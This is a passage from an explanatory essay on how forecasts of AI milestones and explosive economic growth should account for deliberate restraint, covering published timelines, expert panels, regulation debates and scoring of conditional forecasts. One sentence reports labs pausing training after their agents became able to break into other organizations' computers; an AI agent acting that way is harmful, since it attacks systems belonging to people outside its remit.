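The forecaster has to decide what counts as restraint before estimating these numbers. If a two-week pause counts, restraint is quite likely but would barely reduce the 70 per cent. A worldwide ban would reduce it much more, but is less likely. For a more detailed forecast, the forecaster could estimate the probability and effect of each form of restraint, then add up the results in the same way.

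### When fast progress makes restraint likelier

People often hold back because progress has alarmed them. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026 after their agents became capable enough to break into other organizations' computers. The calculation doesn't account for this, because it treats restraint as equally likely whether the technology is advancing quickly or slowly.

To allow for this, the forecaster can separate the cases in which progress is fast enough to reach the milestone by 2028, if nobody interferes, from those in which it is too slow anyway. Fast progress has a 70 per cent chance. Restraint stops the milestone in five out of seven of the fast cases, which leaves a 20 per cent chance of reaching it by 2028. In the table, the total chance of restraint stays at 40 per cent but depends more and more on fast progress.

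| Chance of restraint if progress is fast | Chance of restraint if progress is slow | Overall chance of the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 17% | 45% |
| 57% | 0% | 41% |

The overall chance falls because more of the restraint happens where it makes a difference.

Evidence of faster progress can make the milestone less likely if it also makes restraint more likely. Suppose the chance of restraint is 50 per cent if progress is fast and 17 per cent if it is not, and new evidence raises the chance of fast progress from 70 to 90 per cent. If nothing else changes, the overall forecast rises from 45 to 58 per cent. If the evidence also frightens governments and raises the chance of restraint under fast progress to 80 per cent, the forecast falls to 39 per cent.

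"Without restraint" also becomes ambiguous. If restraint were ruled out from the start, the milestone would have a 70 per cent chance, which is the figure a government needs when deciding whether to act. If we instead wait until 2028 and look only at the cases in which nobody held back, the milestone arrives in 58 per cent of them, because the absence of restraint is a sign that progress was slow.

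### What published AI forecasts assume

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". *Q3.5 Timelines Update* defines this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50 per cent. The biggest reason for the change was METR's report that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace.

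The condition is easy to leave out. It is missing from the post's own title, which continues *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, and from the similar sentence by Kokotajlo in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

The group had been unclear about the condition until August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its forecasters admit that their supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns. They had not thought much about the question, and some had assumed the opposite. They decided to make all their future forecasts conditional on development going "as fast as is technically feasible".

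This condition is stricter than the one in the November post. OpenAI's two-week pause was a departure from the fastest feasible speed, but few people would call it a substantial slowdown. The difference between the two conditions hardly affects a forecast for the end of 2027, but it could matter a great deal in judging whether the forecast was right.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a large panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from April and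 May. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, an even chance that this will happen by 2050. The superforecasters' median for that date was 2047.

The question is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, but not on any assumption about restraint. Removing this condition by multiplying the experts' probabilities by 80 per cent gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. The chance reaches one-half in the late 2050s instead of 2050. These figures are approximate because they treat the panel's median answers as if they came from one person.

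Metaculus, a public forecasting site, also asks forecasters for the actual date. In August 2025 the median answer to *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032, with half the probability between November 2027 and December 2041. By July 2026 the median was October 2032. The August 2025 forecast gave only a 1.4 per cent probability to a date after 2199. If forecasters took the question literally, they thought a permanent worldwide ban was very unlikely.

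Read literally, both questions require people to allow for restraint, since a ban would delay the event they describe. But the wording doesn't prompt people to do so. The AI Futures Project's forecasters work on AI timelines professionally and still overlooked the issue, so some of the hundreds of panellists and website users may well have overlooked it too.

### How much of the disagreement is real

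Some of the gap between the dates 2027, 2032 and 2050 could come from differences in the forecasts' conditions and definitions rather than from disagreement about how fast AI will advance.

Different assumptions about restraint are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the AI Futures Project's forecast and the expert panel's. The middle of the project's range is a 50 per cent chance of fully automated white-collar work before 2028. Suppose this rises to 90 per cent by 2039 if nobody slows development. Restraint could reduce that to the panel's 20 per cent only if it had a 78 per cent chance of completely preventing full automation until then.

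The panel's short-term forecasts also suggest a real disagreement about speed. The median expert expected the best time horizon at 80 per cent success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Expectations of restraint are unlikely to explain such a low forecast for a date only eight months away.

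The AI Futures Project's white-collar milestone requires AI to beat top human experts at virtually all tasks, a higher standard of ability than the panel's 90th percentile. Judged by ability alone, the milestone should come later than the panel's AGI, but the group expects it decades earlier. The panel's requirements on price, public sale and majority agreement could account for a few years of the difference.

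Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the Metaculus question, requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it through text, images and audio. The system must also assemble a model car. A system could take over AI research without being able to do that, which is one reason to expect the Metaculus milestone to come later than a superhuman AI researcher.

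The definition of a milestone also determines which kinds of restraint can delay it. A company could build a superhuman AI researcher, keep it secret and use it only inside its own laboratory. That would meet the AI Futures Project's definition, but not that of Metaculus, which requires a public announcement, or the panel's, which requires the system to be on sale. Restraint on release could therefore delay the Metaculus and panel dates without affecting the AI Futures Project's.

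People who use the same definition and nearly the same condition sometimes differ only slightly. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent, "but not so far under". If nobody had tried to slow development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also notes that people use "timelines" for very different events, such as a capability in a laboratory, effects on the physical world, or the moment when human decisions no longer matter.

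Other disputes are about evidence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. He finds that the length of real-world tasks OpenAI's models could complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October than implied by METR's trend or by *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario.

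Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts with results and finds that most, including his own, underestimated progress. He had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. Naam's and Todd's findings are compatible, because AI can improve faster than forecast on tests and slower than forecast at messy work. Stating the same condition would not settle whether progress on tests or at messy work matters more for automating research.

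### Whether regulation could prevent explosive economic growth

Forecasts of AI's economic effects raise the question of human choice on a larger scale. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as advanced economies do today. They call growth explosive if world output in a year exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 per cent. An economy doubles in about 23 years at 3 per cent annual growth and in 2.6 years at 30 per cent. Over a decade, it becomes a third larger at the lower rate and almost 14 times as large at the higher one.

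The main argument for such growth is that money can buy more machines but cannot quickly produce more workers. If AI could replace people at work, companies could invest their profits in more AI workers, who would produce more output and more new ideas, which would pay for still more AI workers. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth accelerates if

λ/φ + β > 1

where β is the percentage rise in output from 1 per cent more machines and AI workers, and λ/φ measures the returns to research. They use an estimate of 0.32 for λ/φ in the United States, so β only needs to exceed 0.68.

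They consider regulation one of the more serious objections. Governments could limit large training runs, which are hard to hide because they use so much computing equipment. They could also require human supervision in hospitals and courts, or interpret copyright law so strictly that developers ran short of training data. If AI caused large and visible accidents, the public might demand all of these measures.

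#### How strict and widespread the rules would have to be

A simple model in the same paper helps show how much work a law would have to reserve for people. It assumes that one kind of task is hard to replace with another, so the tasks left to people limit the output of the whole economy. In their example, Erdil and Besiroglu set this difficulty near the top of the range they consider plausible. Cheap automation of everything else then multiplies output by at most 1/f², where f is the share of tasks that people still do. The growth rates in the table come from spreading that increase evenly over ten or thirty years.

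| Share of tasks reserved for people | Largest rise in output | Yearly growth over 10 years | Yearly growth over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100-fold | 58% | 17% |
| 25% | 16-fold | 32% | 10% |
| 50% | 4-fold | 15% | 5% |

A law that reserved a tenth of tasks for people could still allow explosive growth if companies automated the rest within a decade. The same law would prevent explosive growth if it also slowed that automation to thirty years. These growth estimates are upper limits, because the model treats AI as infinitely productive at any task it takes over. If tasks are easier to replace than the example assumes, reserving work for people limits growth less.

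Erdil and Besiroglu argue that to prevent explosive growth, regulation would have to spread the effects of AI over several decades. If a government banned advanced AI until 2060 and companies then automated most work in ten years, explosive growth would still happen, but later.

The rules would also have to cover almost every large economy. Suppose one country produces a quarter of world output and AI makes it grow by 40 per cent a year, while strict regulation holds the rest of the world to 3 per cent. After seven years the unregulated country would produce nearly three-quarters of world output, and the world economy would be growing by 30 per cent a year.

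#### Why Erdil and Besiroglu doubt it

They judge it "unlikely" that regulation will block explosive growth. Governments would give up enormous wealth by restraining AI, and might fear that a rival would gain a military advantage. Like Barnett, they expect enforcement to get harder as better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the cost of training. The human brain needs very little energy and data, so an equally capable AI system could eventually cost far less.

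They expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has worked imperfectly, more than the regulation of nuclear power. Arms control did keep the number of nuclear states far below what most forecasters had expected. But nine states have nuclear weapons, and one large economy that left AI unregulated would be enough for explosive growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu's other historical example is weaker. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial technology at home by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate and manufacturers to export machinery. Smugglers took workers, machines and blueprints abroad anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. This is good evidence that valuable knowledge leaks. But England was protecting its lead while developing the same technology as fast as it could, so its failure is little evidence about whether a country could restrain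 itself. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that few technologies in history could have raised output tenfold, so their conclusion depends mostly on the argument about incentives.

#### The critics' replies

The economist Matt Clancy thinks ordinary rules could slow AI without any worldwide agreement. *The Great Inflection?*, his 2023 debate with Besiroglu, covers planning permission, drug trials, aviation approval and the licences that doctors, lawyers and plumbers need. Clancy doesn't think any one of these would prevent explosive growth, but he expects them to combine with shortages of materials, slow experiments and customers who prefer human performers or teachers. Industries that escape all of these obstacles might advance very fast, but their products would become so cheap that those industries would no longer make up much of the economy.

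Many of these rules already exist, so they could slow AI down without a government deciding to restrain it. Companies would have to persuade legislators to remove the rules one by one. Besiroglu replies that the potential wealth would give people strong reasons to change or evade them. He adds that training costs were falling by about 60 per cent a year, or by a factor of about 10,000 in a decade, and that the people who profit from AI could gain enough political power to shape regulation.

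Clancy answers that this reply assumes AI is already very powerful. If licences, slow experiments and other obstacles keep AI's economic benefits modest, nobody will have an overwhelming reason to remove the licences. Who is right may depend on the order of events. Large profits from unregulated industries could pay for a campaign against the remaining rules before other obstacles appear, or the rules could hold until then.

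The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that existing institutions could not cope with explosive growth. According to the article, growth that overcame every legal obstacle would involve massive violations of property rights and a change of political regime. A forecaster who expects explosive growth should therefore include the chance of such an upheaval. The article also questions whether the returns to research measured today would hold if companies could add researchers without limit, an objection that would apply even without regulation.

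Besiroglu gives explosive growth a 65 per cent chance if AI can do most human work, and Clancy gives it 10 to 20 per cent on the same condition. Both estimates allow for regulation. Besiroglu puts the chance of AI that matches people's abilities this century at about 80 per cent, so his overall figure is about 52 per cent, which agrees with the "about even" odds in his paper with Erdil. Comparing the paper's even odds with Clancy's 10 to 20 per cent would understate how much Besiroglu and Clancy disagree, because only Clancy's figure assumes that such AI exists.

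More recent evidence is mostly indirect. Todd finds that AI had not had a large effect on output or employment by October 2026, as most forecasters had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35 per cent chance that it would be a technology of the century, comparable to electricity, a 24 per cent chance that it would be comparable to agriculture, and an 11 per cent chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. Clancy points out that electricity transformed daily life but is hard to find on a chart of American growth per person, which stayed near 2 per cent a year. The outcome the experts consider most likely is therefore compatible with ordinary economic growth.

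### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can influence the decisions it predicts. Moore's law is the best-known example in technology. The philosopher Nordmann (2008) argues in *Singular Simplicity* that the law predicted progress in computer chips so well partly because the industry adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums to keep up.

A shared schedule is especially useful in an industry with many specialized suppliers. A company that makes chip-printing machines has to start work years before anyone can use them. If it expects chip designers, chemical suppliers and factories to be ready for the next generation in two years, it has a good reason to be ready then too. A company that falls behind may lose its customers. The forecast can therefore come true because companies expect each other to act on it. So the long success of Moore's law is poor evidence that technology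 advances regardless of what people decide.

Warnings can also encourage what they warn against. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Marcus compares scenarios such as *AI 2027* to marketing materials for OpenAI and Anthropic, because investors who believe that AGI is close will give those companies more money. He had already made this comparison in an earlier response to the scenario, and he repeated it in November 2025, after Kokotajlo had moved his forecast to a later date. A year later the group moved back to 2027. Marcus's point about investors doesn't depend on which date is right, but it implies that forecasts partly determine even the fastest feasible pace, because the money they attract affects what is feasible.

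A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts, as Kennedy's warning about nuclear proliferation may have done. The AI Futures Project openly hopes its own forecast will do this. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group proposed in July that governments delay superintelligence until 2040, and its November post calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments took this advice, AI would develop later than the group forecast.

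An unconditional forecast can allow for its own effect. Suppose again that the milestone has a 70 per cent chance without restraint and 20 per cent with it, and that the chance of restraint equals whatever probability the forecaster publishes. If p is the published probability, the true chance is 0.7 − 0.5p. Publishing 70 per cent would lower the true chance to 35 per cent, whereas publishing 20 per cent would reassure people and leave it at 60. The forecast is correct only if

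p = 0.7 − 0.5p

which gives p = 47 per cent. In reality nobody knows how strongly readers will react. A forecaster can avoid most of the problem by publishing the conditional forecast, because a government that responds by restraining the technology makes the condition false without making the forecast wrong.

### How to score a warning

Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Suppose the forecaster in the first example published all four numbers, governments then restrained the technology, and the milestone did not arrive by 2028.

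| Forecast | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone if there is no restraint | 70% | None, because the condition failed |
| Restraint | 40% | 0.36 |
| Milestone if there is restraint | 20% | 0.04 |
| Milestone, overall | 50% | 0.25 |

A critic who treated the 70 per cent as a plain prediction would give it 0.49, the worst score, even though nobody had tested the claim.

If a conditional forecast isn't scored when its condition fails, the forecaster can excuse a wrong prediction by claiming that the condition failed. Suppose no superhuman AI researcher has arrived by the end of 2027 and the leading companies have each paused for a month. The AI Futures Project could call this a substantial slowdown, and its critics could disagree. The group could prevent this argument by setting a threshold now, such as a total halt of three months at every leading company.

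Restraint also distorts the track record of conditional forecasts. In the earlier example, where fast progress made restraint more likely, the milestone arrived in only 58 per cent of the cases without restraint, although its chance would have been 70 per cent if nobody had interfered. A forecaster who correctly said 70 per cent many times would look overconfident, because restraint had removed many of the cases in which the milestone would have arrived.

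Progress made before a restraint began can partly test a forecast. In August the AI Futures Project compared the measurable predictions in *AI 2027* with events and found that AI was advancing at 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted speed. That result would still have been a valid test of the forecast if governments had imposed a pause the next day. Progress by developers outside a restrained country can provide another test, though they may have less compute or depend on the leader's work.

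Whether a warning was accurate is a separate question from whether it was useful. If a warning leads to a ban, the predicted disaster won't happen whether or not the warning was correct, so the disaster's absence alone is no reason to credit the forecaster. To judge the warning's accuracy, an investigator has to ask whether the technology was feasible and how dangerous it would have been, much as in any other case of restraint.

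### Whether to leave restraint out

The AI Futures Project considers forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown more informative than trying to estimate every possible level of slowdown. Political decisions are hard to predict, and one accident or election could change them. The group's forecasters know much more about AI research than about politics, so an unconditional forecast, which would also have to predict political decisions, could obscure their best estimates.

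Governments also need to know what will happen if they do nothing. An official who sees a 50 per cent forecast might decide the danger is too small to justify action, without realizing that the number already includes a good chance that the government will act. Climate scientists face a similar problem and publish separate projections for different levels of emissions.

Leaving out restraint has also done little visible harm to recent short-term forecasts. Most of those Todd examined predicted slower progress than occurred, whereas ignoring restraint should have made them too fast. This is weaker evidence about longer forecasts, since a forecast for 2050 has to cover another 24 years of accidents, elections and international agreements.

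Many people need the unconditional forecast because they have no influence over whether restraint happens. A student choosing a career or a pension fund investing in data centres has to plan for what governments and companies will probably do. They can't rely on a forecast that assumes the fastest feasible development, because governments and companies may choose to go slower.

A rough estimate of the chance of restraint is usually better than no estimate. In the first example, reading the 70 per cent as a plain prediction in effect sets that chance at zero. Each ten-point increase in the chance of restraint lowers the overall forecast by five points, so a forecaster who can only place that chance between 20 and 60 per cent still gets an overall forecast between 40 and 60 per cent.

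A forecaster can also publish the separate estimates and let readers combine them. The AI Futures Project has part of what this requires, a simulation of training runs that it added to its model in August, partly to predict the effects of policies that reduce compute. In the example, a government could use the 70 and 20 per cent estimates to decide whether to act, and a pension fund could use the 50 per cent estimate. Either could replace the 40 per cent chance of restraint with its own estimate.
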